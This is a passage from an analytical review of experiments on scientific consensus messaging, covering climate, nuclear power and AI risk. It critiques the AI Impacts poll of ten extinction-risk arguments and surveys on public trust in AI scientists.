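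She then learns that climate scientists agree with the claim. Of the 40 fields that would agree, 30 are judging a true claim, so her belief in the claim rises from 50% to 75%. The agreement also makes her more suspicious of the scientists. Half of the 40 fields are skilled and half are biased, so her belief that climate scientists are skilled rises from 40% to 50%, while her belief that they are biased rises from 20% to 50%.

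### The 2024 credibility experiment

The same team looked for this pattern in a larger experiment, reported in *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024), with 2,545 Americans who closely matched the national population. Participants imagined that a survey had found 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreeing that humans cause climate change. At each level, they rated their own belief in this claim from 0 to 100. They also rated the skill and bias of the scientists who agreed and of those who dissented. Skill meant the chance that an unbiased scientist would discern the truth, and bias meant the chance that a scientist would express an opinion regardless of the evidence.

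Before these questions, 837 participants read a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science, and 861 read about the institutional constraints that limit bias in the field. The remaining 847, the control group, read neither, so their answers show the effect of the imagined level of agreement on its own.

| Rating by the control group | Change for each 10-point rise in consensus |
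|---|---|
| Own belief in human-caused climate change | +2.4 |
| Skill of scientists who agree | +1.5 |
| Bias of scientists who agree | +1.1 |
| Skill of scientists who dissent | +1.1 |
| Bias of scientists who dissent | +1.1 |

At this rate, a rise from 50% to 97% agreement corresponds to an increase of about 11 points in belief in climate change. Like the listener in the invented example, participants also rated scientists as both more skilled and more biased as agreement rose. The team detected no difference between Democrats and Republicans in how any of the five ratings changed with agreement. It did detect one such difference in its earlier study of 493 participants. As agreement rose, Democrats rated the scientists in the majority as less biased, while Republicans and independents rated them as more biased.

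The team then used a mediation model to split the effect of consensus on climate belief into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through opinions of scientists. The indirect part made up 45% of the total, although the paper's abstract gives "up to about 40%". More than half of the indirect part came from the perceived skill of scientists. The indirect share is very uncertain, because it was 40% in a second sample of 521 people and only 9% in a third, preregistered sample of 1,446.

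The division also has the same weakness as tests of the gateway belief model, since nobody randomly assigned participants' opinions of scientists. This problem is worse here because participants who answer the same question at five levels can see what the experimenters are varying and may simply move every slider up.

Responses also varied a lot around the averages. For 26% of the control group, belief in climate change tended to fall as agreement rose, and 54% lowered their belief when the imagined figure went from 97% to 99%. Imprecise use of the slider probably explains many of the falls over that last step, since the average trend predicts a rise of only half a point, though some people may find near-unanimity too good to be true. Imprecision is a less convincing explanation for the 42% who lowered their belief between 50% and 75%, where the trend predicts a rise of six points.

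If the team is right, these differences should depend on what each person infers about scientists. Changes in the ratings of scientists explained 12% of the variation in how far belief moved at each step, while a competing model that used party, age, education, income and trust in academic scientists explained 7%. This favours the team's account over a purely political one but leaves most of the variation unexplained. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, an experiment on vaccination, found that ideology did not predict how far people changed their consensus estimates, but general trust in scientists did.

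### Trying to raise the scientists' credibility

The two paragraphs provide a better test, because Orchinik and colleagues randomly assigned people to them. The paragraph on the history of climate science raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points, with a 95% credible interval (the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, if the model is right) from 0.4 to 4.4. That is about as much as ten extra points of consensus. The paragraph also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agree by 2.1 points and probably lowered that of the dissenters by about as much.

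The paragraph on institutions probably raised the perceived skill of the majority too, by 1.9 points. But the team estimated only a 73% probability that it raised belief in climate change at all, so the abstract overstates the result by crediting both paragraphs with an increase. Neither paragraph changed perceived bias much, even though one was about constraints on bias.

The success of the history paragraph doesn't prove that a consensus cue works better when scientists have a better reputation. A paragraph about the foundations of climate science may persuade readers partly by giving them reasons to accept the science itself. The control group read nothing in its place, so some of the difference could also come from being reminded of the topic. To isolate credibility, experimenters would need a text that gives readers reasons to trust the scientists without discussing their subject, and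 a control text of similar length. An equivalent paragraph about forecasts of extinction from AI would also be hard to write, because the forecasters have no record of past successes to describe.

### Telling people that 65% of scientists agree

Lower levels of agreement were only hypothetical in that experiment. Bullock and Courtel (2026), in *Using consensus messaging and social identity to influence perceptions about nuclear power*, instead used a real survey result. Their message stated that 65% of scientists support expanding nuclear energy to generate electricity in the United States. The figure comes from a 2015 Pew Research Center survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, most of whom are not specialists in nuclear power.

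The analysis covered 1,634 Americans (1,624 according to the abstract) recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. There were 901 Democrats and 733 Republicans, with independents placed in the party they usually vote for. Each participant first guessed what percentage of one group supports expanding nuclear energy. The group was scientists for 687 participants, their own party for 547 and the other party for 400. A message then showed the actual percentage for five seconds. Participants guessed again, then answered questions about their interest in science, their trust in scientists and their view of nuclear energy, such as how safe, clean or expensive it is. Some messages said "atomic" instead of "nuclear", which made no significant difference to attitudes towards it.

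Estimates rose 9.1 points more among people who read about scientists than among people who read about a party. Given the average change across the whole sample, this implies that those who read about scientists raised their estimates by about 12 points, almost exactly as much as in the 2015 climate experiment. Reading that a modest majority of scientists hold a view can evidently correct people's estimates of what scientists believe, at least for a few minutes.

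The results for attitudes are much harder to interpret. In the mediation analysis, a larger rise in the estimate went with lower trust and interest in science and a less favourable view of nuclear power. Bullock and Courtel suggest that people may feel bad when they discover that their perception differs from what scientists believe. A simpler explanation is that people who already disliked nuclear power started with lower estimates, and so raised them more. If one participant dislikes nuclear power and guesses that 30% of scientists support it, and another likes it and guesses 65%, both might answer 65% after the message without changing their attitudes. The first would have raised their estimate by 35 points and the second not at all, so an analysis of the two would associate a large rise with dislike of nuclear power, even though the message had put neither of them off.

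The paper also reports that larger rises went with more favourable attitudes. This seems to contradict the mediation result, probably because of the test used. The reported significance levels make sense only if the analysis treated each size of change as a separate category. Such a test can show that average attitudes differ between categories, but not that they improve as the change gets larger. In any case, the experiment cannot show whether the scientists' figure makes people more favourable to nuclear power, because every participant read a message.

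The more conservative participants were, the less the message about scientists raised their consensus estimates, with a gap of about seven points between the two ends of the seven-point political scale. In the American climate experiment of 2019, by contrast, conservatives raised their estimates more than liberals did. Republicans support nuclear power more than Democrats do, so conservatives cannot simply have been rejecting an unwelcome conclusion. Distrust of scientists could explain the result, as could higher initial estimates among conservatives, which would have left them less to correct.

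Participants who read about their own party raised their estimates 6.8 points less than those who read about the other party. People who overestimate support within their own party would show this result if they believed the message. For example, a Democrat who guesses that half of Democrats favour expansion, and then reads a lower figure, should lower the guess. Bullock and Courtel instead compare the result to a backfire effect, in which a message moves people away from its content.

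### A majority is weaker evidence, and a forecast is not a vote

Readers can ignore a few dissenters when experts are nearly unanimous, but when 35% of scientists dissent, readers have to decide how to interpret the disagreement. If the evidence for a claim were clear, skilled scientists would probably agree on it more widely. A reader who gives the claim a 50% chance might therefore think that a split near 65% has a probability of 0.3 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, which would raise her estimate to 60%. A reader who had expected 90% agreement might become less confident in the claim. Readers do lower their estimates when a figure is below what they expected, as Kerr and Wilson found with their 63% message about climate change.

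If 100 scientists judged a question independently, each with a 60% chance of being right, a split of 65 to 35 would favour the majority by (0.6 / 0.4)³⁰, or about 190,000 to 1. Real scientists read the same papers and share many assumptions, so their opinions are far from 100 separate pieces of evidence. Readers therefore need some idea of how the opinions were formed to interpret the percentage, especially when AI researchers are estimating something that has never happened.

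The nuclear message is closer than the climate message to most of the cues available for AI, such as the report that about half of AI researchers put the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. In both the nuclear message and this report, many experts fall on the other side. But the AI researchers disagree about the size of a risk, while the scientists in the nuclear message disagree about whether to expand nuclear power, which is a policy preference that depends on costs and values as well as facts. A scientist can believe that reactors are perfectly safe and still oppose building more because they are expensive, so the 35% who dissent do not necessarily doubt that reactors are safe.

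An extinction estimate is a forecast, so disagreement about it does reveal doubt about what will happen. But the dissenters may still believe there is a danger. Researchers who answer 8% and 12% nearly agree, yet a message built on a 10% threshold counts them as disagreeing. The nuclear message also reassures people about a technology with decades of operating history, while the AI cue warns them about something new. The finding that most researchers want society to give AI safety research higher priority is a better match for the nuclear message, because it too reports a preference about what people should do.

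### Resentment of being told what to think

Some researchers propose that consensus messages fail because they provoke reactance. Climate Matters' *When communication meets reactance* quotes a definition of reactance as a state "triggered by a perceived threat to one's freedom of thought or action". A person in this state gets angry, thinks up counterarguments and resists the message to feel independent again. A consensus cue seems likely to provoke this, since its point is that readers should defer to experts.

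Psychologists have argued about whether consensus messages cause reactance. Rode, Dent and Ditto recount the dispute in *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (2022). In 2019 Ma and colleagues reported that a consensus message increased reactance among people who doubt climate change, particularly Republicans and independents, and that this reduced their support for climate policy. In their reply, *Exposure to Scientific Consensus Does Not Cause Psychological Reactance* (2019), van der Linden and colleagues tried to replicate the result in a large national sample and found no reactance, although conservatives considered the message more manipulative than liberals did. In 2021 Chinn and Hart tried both teams' procedures and found more reactance among people who saw a consensus message, mainly because of Republicans' responses. Van der Linden's team answered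 that the political difference was small.

A reader's irritation matters to a communicator only if it changes what the reader believes. Rode and colleagues therefore pooled 20 American experiments with 19,200 participants. Consensus messages had an effect size of 0.09 on attitudes to climate change. The estimate was 0.11 for liberals and 0.06 for conservatives, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for conservatives ran from about zero to 0.13, so a substantial average backfire among them is very unlikely. Other kinds of climate message had similarly small effects on both groups.

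With only 20 samples, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate difference between liberals and conservatives, and it covers no study after 2019. Orchinik and colleagues cite later work across about 60 countries in which consensus messages worked for liberals but not other groups. Reactance could still weaken the cue's effect on some readers without reversing its average effect.

Reactance is also hard to tell from ordinary distrust. A reader who believes that scientists would agree on a false claim will argue with the message and may well be annoyed by it, but can still be reasoning as Bayes' rule requires. Distrust alone can even lower belief in the claim. Suppose someone thinks climate scientists are engaged in a deception, and so would agree with probability 0.9 if the claim were false and 0.7 if it were true. Learning that they agree should lower that person's belief in the claim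 from 50% to about 44%. Gentler wording might help if the problem is resentment, but a distrustful reader needs a reason to think that the scientists would have disagreed had the claim been false.

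## The AI Impacts test of ten arguments, where expert opinion did worst

The experiments so far used messages about the climate, food and nuclear power. In 2024 Katja Grace, the lead author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, and Nathan Young, a guest author at AI Impacts, tested ten arguments that AI poses an extinction risk. Some Americans read about what experts think of the risk, while others read one of nine arguments that did not appeal to experts. They reported the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* Expert opinion did worst of the ten at raising people's extinction estimates. Grace and Young found this interesting because people constantly cite experts in public to justify concern about extinction.

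### Ten arguments and a text about music

Grace and Young polled about 570 people in four rounds, with 500 in the main one. According to a reply in the comments at AI Impacts, they recruited participants through Positly, an online recruitment service, and probably required only that they be in America. The sample therefore may not resemble the American public.

Each participant first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity go extinct or "be substantially disempowered". They then read one text, said whether they understood it and what they thought of it, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again. The text was either one of the ten arguments or a control, which argued that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Grace and Young introduced every text, including the control, in the same words, as an argument that advanced AI "might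 threaten humanity".

The table groups the eleven texts by how much they raised extinction estimates. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) sets out the arguments in more detail.

| Effect on estimates | Text | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | Human non-alignment | AI could give some people the power to create a future that others would consider catastrophic |
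| Highest | Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up the invention and spread of other dangerous technologies |
| Highest | Speed | Events will move too fast for people to control |
| Middle | Second species | More capable AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals |
| Middle | Competent non-aligned agents | Highly capable AI systems will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare |
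| Middle | Inferiority | People will hand most decisions to AI and lose control of the future |
| Low | Black boxes | Nobody understands how AI systems work inside |
| Low | Large impacts | A technology with very large effects is more likely to bring large risks |
| Low | Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition, which can produce results nobody wants |
| Low | Music (control) | AI might contribute a lot to music production |
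| Last | Expert opinion | Experts give extinction a substantial probability |

The first premise of the expert-opinion argument is that the people best placed to judge the risk are AI researchers, forecasting experts, specialists in AI risk, relevant social scientists and some others. The second is that the median members of these groups often give "substantial credence" to extinction or similar disempowerment. The argument is a consensus cue with an explicit reason for deferring to the experts, but it includes none of the experts' own reasons for worrying.

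The published versions of the argument differ in a number that participants may have seen. *Ten arguments*, published on 13 August 2024, gives "0.4% to 5%" as its example of substantial credence, while AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, last edited two days later, gives only "5%". A commenter on the poll results also quoted the argument with 5% alone. Grace and Young ran the polls while writing the list, and their account of the results links to the arguments without reprinting them, so participants could have read either version or an earlier draft.

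Both versions describe a rather low number as substantial. A reader commenting on the list at AI Impacts pointed out that someone who cites a 5% risk clearly isn't arguing that extinction is likely. A participant who thought the same might accept the whole text and see no reason to raise an estimate already above 5%.

### What changed after people read the texts

In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same answer. Among people who read one of the ten real arguments, which were written to persuade readers that AI could end humanity, the average estimate rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

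The overall rise could be due to chance. In a sample of 500, the percentages correspond to about 100 people who moved up and 75 who moved down. If each person who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

Participants' ratings of how compelling the texts were are hard to reconcile with their estimates. All eleven texts averaged between 2 and 3 out of 5. The music text had the third-highest rating, although it was third from the bottom at raising estimates. Grace and Young considered this "a bit of a blow" to the idea that the public can tell an argument from random noise. A more charitable explanation is that participants rated the music text on the claim it made. AI may well contribute a lot to music production, and a text can make that case well without giving anyone a reason to fear extinction.

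The control text about music also makes the changes in estimates harder to interpret. Its opening words told participants that they were about to read about a threat to humanity, which might raise some estimates by itself. Everyone read a text between their two estimates, so the poll didn't measure how much answers change when people simply answer twice. Only two texts did worse than the control, and expert opinion was one of them.

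Some answers were odd. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. In a group of 45 readers, that answer alone would lower the average by about 0.6 percentage points, almost half the average rise for the real arguments.

An earlier version of the texts listed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 people who read it, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. A split as uneven as 21 to 7 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The counterargument to expert opinion was that most of the groups cited have no demonstrated skill at forecasting. Grace and Young removed all the counterarguments before the main round, so this one cannot explain why expert opinion came last there. It does show that the effect of such a text might be fragile in a newspaper article, where a sceptic is often quoted next.

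### How much 45 people per text can reveal

Five hundred people divided among eleven texts gives about 45 readers for each. To see what a group of that size can detect, suppose an experimenter compares two groups of n people, each answering once. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d with the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

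The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Because the formula divides by the square of d, halving the effect quadruples the number of people required. For the climate message's effect of 0.05 on worry, this gives 15.7 / 0.0025, or the 6,300 people per group mentioned earlier. Turning the formula round gives the smallest effect that 45 people per group can reliably detect:

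d = √(15.7 / 45) ≈ 0.6

This is larger than the climate message's effect on perceived consensus in the 27 countries, and several times as large as any effect on people's own beliefs in the large climate experiments.

The poll can do better than this because everyone gave an estimate before reading, so an experimenter can compare changes. The formula then becomes

n ≈ 15.7 × 2(1 − r) / d²

where r is the correlation between people's first and second answers. If r is 0.5, asking twice brings no saving at all. If r is 0.9, it reduces the required sample by four fifths.

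| Effect size d | People per group, one answer each | People per group, comparing changes with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 1,260 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 310 |
| 0.20 | 390 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 44 | 9 |

The correlation in the AI Impacts poll was probably fairly high, since 65% of participants repeated their answer, but jumps like the one from 26% to 0% would reduce it. Even with a correlation of 0.9, a poll with 45 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about 0.26 standard deviations or more. If the standard deviation of the estimates was 26 points, which is plausible when some people answer near zero and others far above half, that is about 7 points. The average rise was 1.3 points, or 0.05 standard deviations, so the poll was much too small to distinguish one ordinary argument from another.

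Expert opinion's last place is weak evidence for the same reason. Even if all eleven texts had worked equally well, one would have come last, and expert opinion had a 1 in 11 chance of being that one.

The ranking as a whole looks less random. Grace and Young report that the four texts they considered worst (black boxes, large impacts, multi-agent dynamics and the music control) did roughly worst. If those four and expert opinion filled the bottom five places, as their description suggests, a random ordering would put all four there about one time in 66. But the match means little if they formed their opinion of the texts after seeing the results.

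Grace and Young call their test a "small and scrappy poll", meant to satisfy their own curiosity, and warn that they did no careful analysis or error checking. It would be unfair to hold them to the standard of a preregistered experiment, and a mistake to cite the poll as proof that expert opinion does not persuade people.

### When 5% is a reassuring number

Participants' estimates before they read anything averaged 24%, with a median of 11%. The commenter who quoted the 5% figure at AI Impacts used these numbers to explain what they took to be a downward shift among readers of the expert-opinion text. The commenter thought that people first state a higher probability than they believe, then move it towards the experts' number. They doubted that the typical person really believes there is a one-in-nine chance of extinction, because the world would look very different if so.

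The movement towards the experts' number is a case of anchoring. A simple model treats the new estimate as a weighted average of the old estimate and the cue:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × cue

Here w is the weight the person gives to the cue, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for copying it. With a weight of 0.2 and a cue of 5%, someone who starts at 24% ends at

0.8 × 24% + 0.2 × 5% = 20.2%

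The table gives the results for three starting points. The last column uses 0.4%, the lowest value in the range in the other version of the text.

| Starting estimate | After a cue of 5% | After a cue of 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| 11% | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| 24% | 20.2% | 19.3% |

The uncertainty about which wording people read therefore matters little for those who started with a high estimate of the risk. It matters for someone who started at 1%, whose estimate rises after one cue and falls after the other.

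In this model, the average change in a group depends only on the group's average starting point, so a group that starts at 24% falls by 3.8 points on average. A much smaller weight would be enough to spoil the message. If the text would otherwise have raised estimates by 1.3 points, like a typical argument in the poll, a weight of 0.07 on the 5% figure would cancel the whole rise:

0.07 × (24 − 5) ≈ 1.3

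Anchoring could thus easily account for the size of the fall, even without the commenter's other claim that people overstate their beliefs. That claim affects what the fall would mean. If a participant wrote 24% without believing it and then settled on 20%, they may be just as worried as before and have only given a more considered answer. If they did believe it, the experts have reassured them.

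About two thirds of participants repeated their first answer, so most did not behave like the model. If only 35% of people move, they would need an average weight of nearly 0.6 to bring the whole group's average to 0.2. This could happen if a minority largely adopted the experts' figure while everyone else ignored it.

Grace and Young have published the individual answers, which would allow a better test than the ranking does. If people move towards 5%, those who started above it should come down and those who started below it should go up. But a similar pattern can appear without any cue. Someone whose settled view is around 15% might type 30% the first time and 15% the second, which looks like a move towards the experts. Readers of the music text would show the same accidental falls, so they are the right comparison. With a weight of 0.2, each extra 10 points in the starting estimate should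 go with 2 more points of decline among readers of the expert text than among readers of the music text.

The poll might be large enough to detect an average effect of this kind. A fall of 3.8 points for expert opinion and a rise of 1.3 for the other arguments would be a gap of 5.1 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation was 26 points. Comparing the about 45 readers of the expert text with the about 410 people who read another real argument would detect that gap about 80% of the time if r was 0.9, but half the time if r was 0.8. Grace and Young did not report such a test.

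A move towards 5% could also be sensible. Someone who has hardly thought about AI and guesses 24% has a good reason to lower the guess after learning that most of the people who study it would say 5%. Ordinary anchoring would occur even if the number were unrelated to the question, like the 97% of dentists in the 27-country study's control message. To separate the two, an experimenter could show some participants the experts' 5% and others an irrelevant 5%, such as the share of musicians who play the viola. Whatever the reason for the fall, a campaigner trying to alarm people with the experts' figure would have failed.

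A campaigner might also cite the newest AI Impacts survey of researchers, which has a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on its general question. Both are below the 24% average in the public poll, so under the weighted-average model neither would raise the average estimate in a similar sample. The 18.3% mean would still raise the estimate of the median person, who started at 11%. A much higher estimate from a single expert, such as Geoffrey Irving's of about half, would raise the average, but it would represent only one person's view.

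A message about the share of researchers who hold a view, such as "half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more", gives readers two numbers. Some might anchor on the 10% and others on the half, so a test of the 5% message may not predict the effect of this one.

### The same risk at 5% or at 1 in 15 million

Grace and Young also varied how people entered their answers. Some typed a number, some used a slider and some pressed a button for a range, such as 1–5% or 5–25%. People who used buttons gave substantially lower estimates before reading anything. Young thought the buttons for "less than 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable. People who used sliders changed their answers more often in both directions. Some of these changes probably didn't reflect a change of mind, because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same spot.

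Buttons create a particular problem for a cue of 5%. To calculate averages, Grace and Young replaced each range with something like its geometric mean, the square root of its two ends multiplied together:

√(5 × 25) ≈ 11.2%

The 1–5% range converts to about 2.2%, and the 5–25% range to about 11%. Someone who moves from 6% to 4% therefore counts as falling by 9 points, while someone who moves from 24% to 6% counts as not moving. The poll's median of 11% may just be the converted value of the 5–25% button.

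The experts' 5% is the boundary between two answer buttons, so a participant who fully accepts it can press either one. A participant who averages it with a higher estimate stays above 5%, so this kind of anchoring can't move anyone from the 5–25% button to the one below. A text box would record the drop in that person's estimate. Whether anchoring appears in the results therefore depends partly on where the experimenters placed the boundaries.

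The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect of question format in a public survey that accompanied its 2022 forecasting tournament. The institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* covers 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post Williams wrote with the institute. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median chance of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause, and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

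In a follow-up survey of the same sample, the institute listed ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Participants then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Question | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
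| Human extinction by 2100 | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The participants' view of the world is very unlikely to have changed this much between the two surveys. The new medians are close to the odds for a newborn becoming president, which suggests that the examples acted as anchors. But the institute also replaced percentages with odds when it added the examples. People often use "1 in a million" for remote possibilities and percentages for things like elections, so the format alone might have lowered the answers. Separating the two effects would require at least four groups, with and without the examples, answering in percentages or in odds.

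Neither format obviously measures what people really think, and many people may not have a stable estimate. People who think extinction is possible but remote may overstate its probability when they type a percentage, since whole numbers leave little room below 1%. People who have just read about lightning and presidents may understate it, because the examples lead them to look for something even rarer.

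This instability changes the expected effect of a consensus cue. If someone answering in the second format puts extinction from AI at 1 in 30 million and gives the experts' 5% a weight of 0.2, their new estimate is about 1%. People may instead average such tiny odds as ratios, which would give about 1 in 1.7 million. Either way, the cue makes this person more pessimistic, whereas with the same weight it made the person at 24% more optimistic.

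The way an experimenter asks for extinction estimates could therefore determine whether the 5% message appears to raise or lower them. Asking people how worried they are, on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely", would avoid much of this problem, because they cannot copy 5% onto such a scale.

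## The 2026 experiments on consensus about beneficial AI

The AI Impacts poll measured whether expert opinion changed people's own estimates, but not whether it changed what they thought experts believed. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI*, published online in *Science Communication* in February 2026, reports two preregistered experiments that measured both, using messages favourable to AI instead of warnings. The team, from the University of Maryland, Texas Tech University and Stony Brook University, applied the gateway belief model to AI used for the good of society. The abstract gives the direction of the effects, but not their size, the number of participants or the wording of the messages.

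According to the abstract, the messages worked through this chain:

message → perceived consensus → favourable beliefs and hope → support for AI research and willingness to raise awareness

Hope takes the place that worry has in the climate version of the model. A person can hope that AI will cure diseases and also worry that people will lose control of it, so a message that makes readers more hopeful about AI does not necessarily make them less afraid of it.

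### An indirect effect on support

The team reports that the messages increased support for AI research indirectly, by raising perceived consensus. As Kerr and Wilson's climate message showed, an indirect effect can appear even when the treatment and control groups have almost the same views afterward. The team claims only the indirect effect in the abstract, which does not establish whether people who read the messages supported AI research more than people who did not.

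As in the climate experiments, random assignment tests only the first step in the chain, so general enthusiasm for technology could explain the later links.

Support for AI research is also an unreliable measure of concern about AI. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, report a nationally representative survey of 2,519 American adults from October 2025. 61.2% at least somewhat supported research involving AI, and 69.5% at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes. These shares total 130.7%, so at least 30.7% of respondents held both views. Some people may support AI research because they are worried and want scientists to make AI safer.

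### Whether scientists can work together

The route through beliefs was stronger among people with a low opinion of scientists' ability to work together effectively, while the route through hope was stronger among those with a high opinion of it. The team calls this perceived ability collective scientific efficacy.

The result for hope makes sense. People usually hope for something when they want it and think it is achievable. Learning that scientists agree about the benefits of AI gives readers a reason to want those benefits, but readers who think scientists cannot cooperate have less reason to expect them. It is less obvious why the message's effect through beliefs should be weaker among people who think scientists cooperate well. They may already have favourable beliefs about AI, leaving less room for the message to change them.

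The team recommends combining consensus cues with efficacy cues (messages that scientists can work together effectively). That advice is sound if telling people about scientists' cooperation changes how they respond to the consensus. If the team only measured participants' existing opinions of scientists, those with high opinions may have responded differently for other reasons, such as trusting science more in general. Eom and colleagues found that support for AI research was 74.9% among respondents who gave science the most authority as a source of knowledge and guidance, and 50.2% among those who gave it the least.

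An efficacy cue might work against a warning. Readers who learn that most AI researchers see a serious danger, and that these researchers cooperate very well, could conclude that the researchers will probably deal with it. Readers might then worry less and support research more. That would suit a campaigner who wants more AI safety research, but not one who wants to slow AI development.

### How much agreement there is to report

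A message about the benefits of AI faces the same difficulty as one about its risks, because experts are far from unanimous. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* cites a Pew survey in which 56% of AI experts, defined as people who had written or presented AI conference papers, expected AI to have positive effects on society. The article adds that scientists as a whole are less optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 figure for its expert panel was almost the same as Pew's, at 57.5%. A communicator could probably find near-unanimity on a narrower claim, such as whether AI can help doctors read scans, but that would tell readers little about AI in general.

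A consensus of this size can lower belief among people who are already convinced. *Surveys on the Existence of Extraterrestrial Intelligent Life* (2025) describes an experiment in which people learned that 58.2% of experts believe in intelligent life elsewhere. The analysis covered only the 5,106 of 6,114 participants who later identified the figure correctly. Almost 95% of them thought such life definitely or probably exists, and this share barely changed. But the share answering "definitely" fell from 60.5% to 55.7%, and average belief fell slightly (effect size −0.11).

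Few people have much at stake in the existence of aliens, so the result may not apply to AI. If it does, a reader who assumes that nearly all AI experts are optimists could become less hopeful after learning that 56% are.

### What Americans think of AI scientists

The cue also depends on the experts' reputation. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) compared Americans' views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. In national probability samples, 1,716 people answered questions about AI and science in general in February 2025, and 1,538 answered questions about climate science in November 2023. Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. The table gives some of the averages, and higher numbers always mean a more favourable view.

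| Quality | AI scientists | Climate scientists | Scientists in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 3.65 | 3.83 | 3.91 |
| Trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.62 | 3.56 |
| Share the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.31 | 3.19 |
| Unbiased in their area | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.24 |
| Avoid unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.99 | 2.85 |

Walter and colleagues attribute the poor overall rating of AI scientists to the belief that their work has unintended consequences. AI scientists did score lowest on that item, but trustworthiness deserves as much attention, because they scored 0.65 points below climate scientists on trustworthiness and 0.66 below them on unintended consequences. The gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was larger on trustworthiness than on unintended consequences.

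The competence gap is much smaller, with AI scientists rated 0.18 points below climate scientists. Americans apparently consider AI scientists fairly able but doubt their motives and values. A reader with that opinion will expect AI scientists to call their work beneficial whether or not it is, so their agreement is weak evidence. The climate message had only small effects on beliefs, even though people trust climate scientists more.

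Politics is less of an obstacle for AI. On the combined five-point scale, liberals rated climate scientists 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, but the gap for AI scientists in 2025 was 0.28. Political ideology explained 31% of the variation in views of climate scientists and 2% for AI scientists. Eom and colleagues found little division over risk either. When rating how risky AI is for society, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans chose one of the top two categories. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter cautions that AI has not been politicised, "at least not yet".

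People's support for federal funding of AI research was also more closely associated with the benefits they saw in AI science than with the credibility of its scientists. In 2025 the standardised coefficients, which put the two on a common scale, were 0.31 for benefit and 0.16 for credibility. For climate science they were almost reversed, at 0.16 and 0.33. These are correlations, but they suggest that a message can win support for AI research by convincing people of its benefits, even if they don't much trust the scientists. A warning from the same scientists couldn't rely on perceived benefits to make up for low trust.

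### The same message from a scientist or a journalist

If people distrust AI scientists, the same information might persuade them more when it comes from someone else. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with a representative US sample of 2,142 people. Some participants read that AI reduces energy use and speeds up the move away from fossil fuels. Others read that AI uses as much energy as whole nations. Each text came from either an academic researcher or a news outlet, and a control group read nothing.

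Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The messages changed the rating by these amounts.

| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the message had a large effect, but the messenger had almost none. Brodeur and colleagues compared the messengers on many outcomes and found a significant difference on only one, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

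This doesn't show that expert authority is useless. The journalists were reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on science, and no group read the same facts from someone with no claim to expertise. The texts also gave readers information about energy use, which left the messenger less to add than in a consensus cue, where the experts' opinion is the whole message. If the five groups were about equal in size, each had around 430 people, enough to reliably detect an effect size of about 0.19. The study could easily have missed a messenger effect as small as most of the climate message's effects on people's own beliefs.

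The negative message also affected views unrelated to energy. It lowered participants' expectations of AI's impact on humanity by 10.5 points, while the positive message did not significantly change them. Warnings might affect people's general opinion of AI more easily than praise does. Brodeur and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that the negative text discussed AI in general while the positive one mainly discussed the energy efficiency of buildings.

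### Expert testimony or shown evidence

Kim's doctoral dissertation at the University of Missouri, *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (2025), tested whether experts persuade better by stating conclusions or by showing how they reached them. The 1,435 participants either read one of four versions of an article about the effects of climate change in Miami or were in a control condition. Two versions used "testimonial" evidence, which relies on readers trusting the experts' conclusions. The other two used "demonstrative" evidence, which explains the scientific work behind them.

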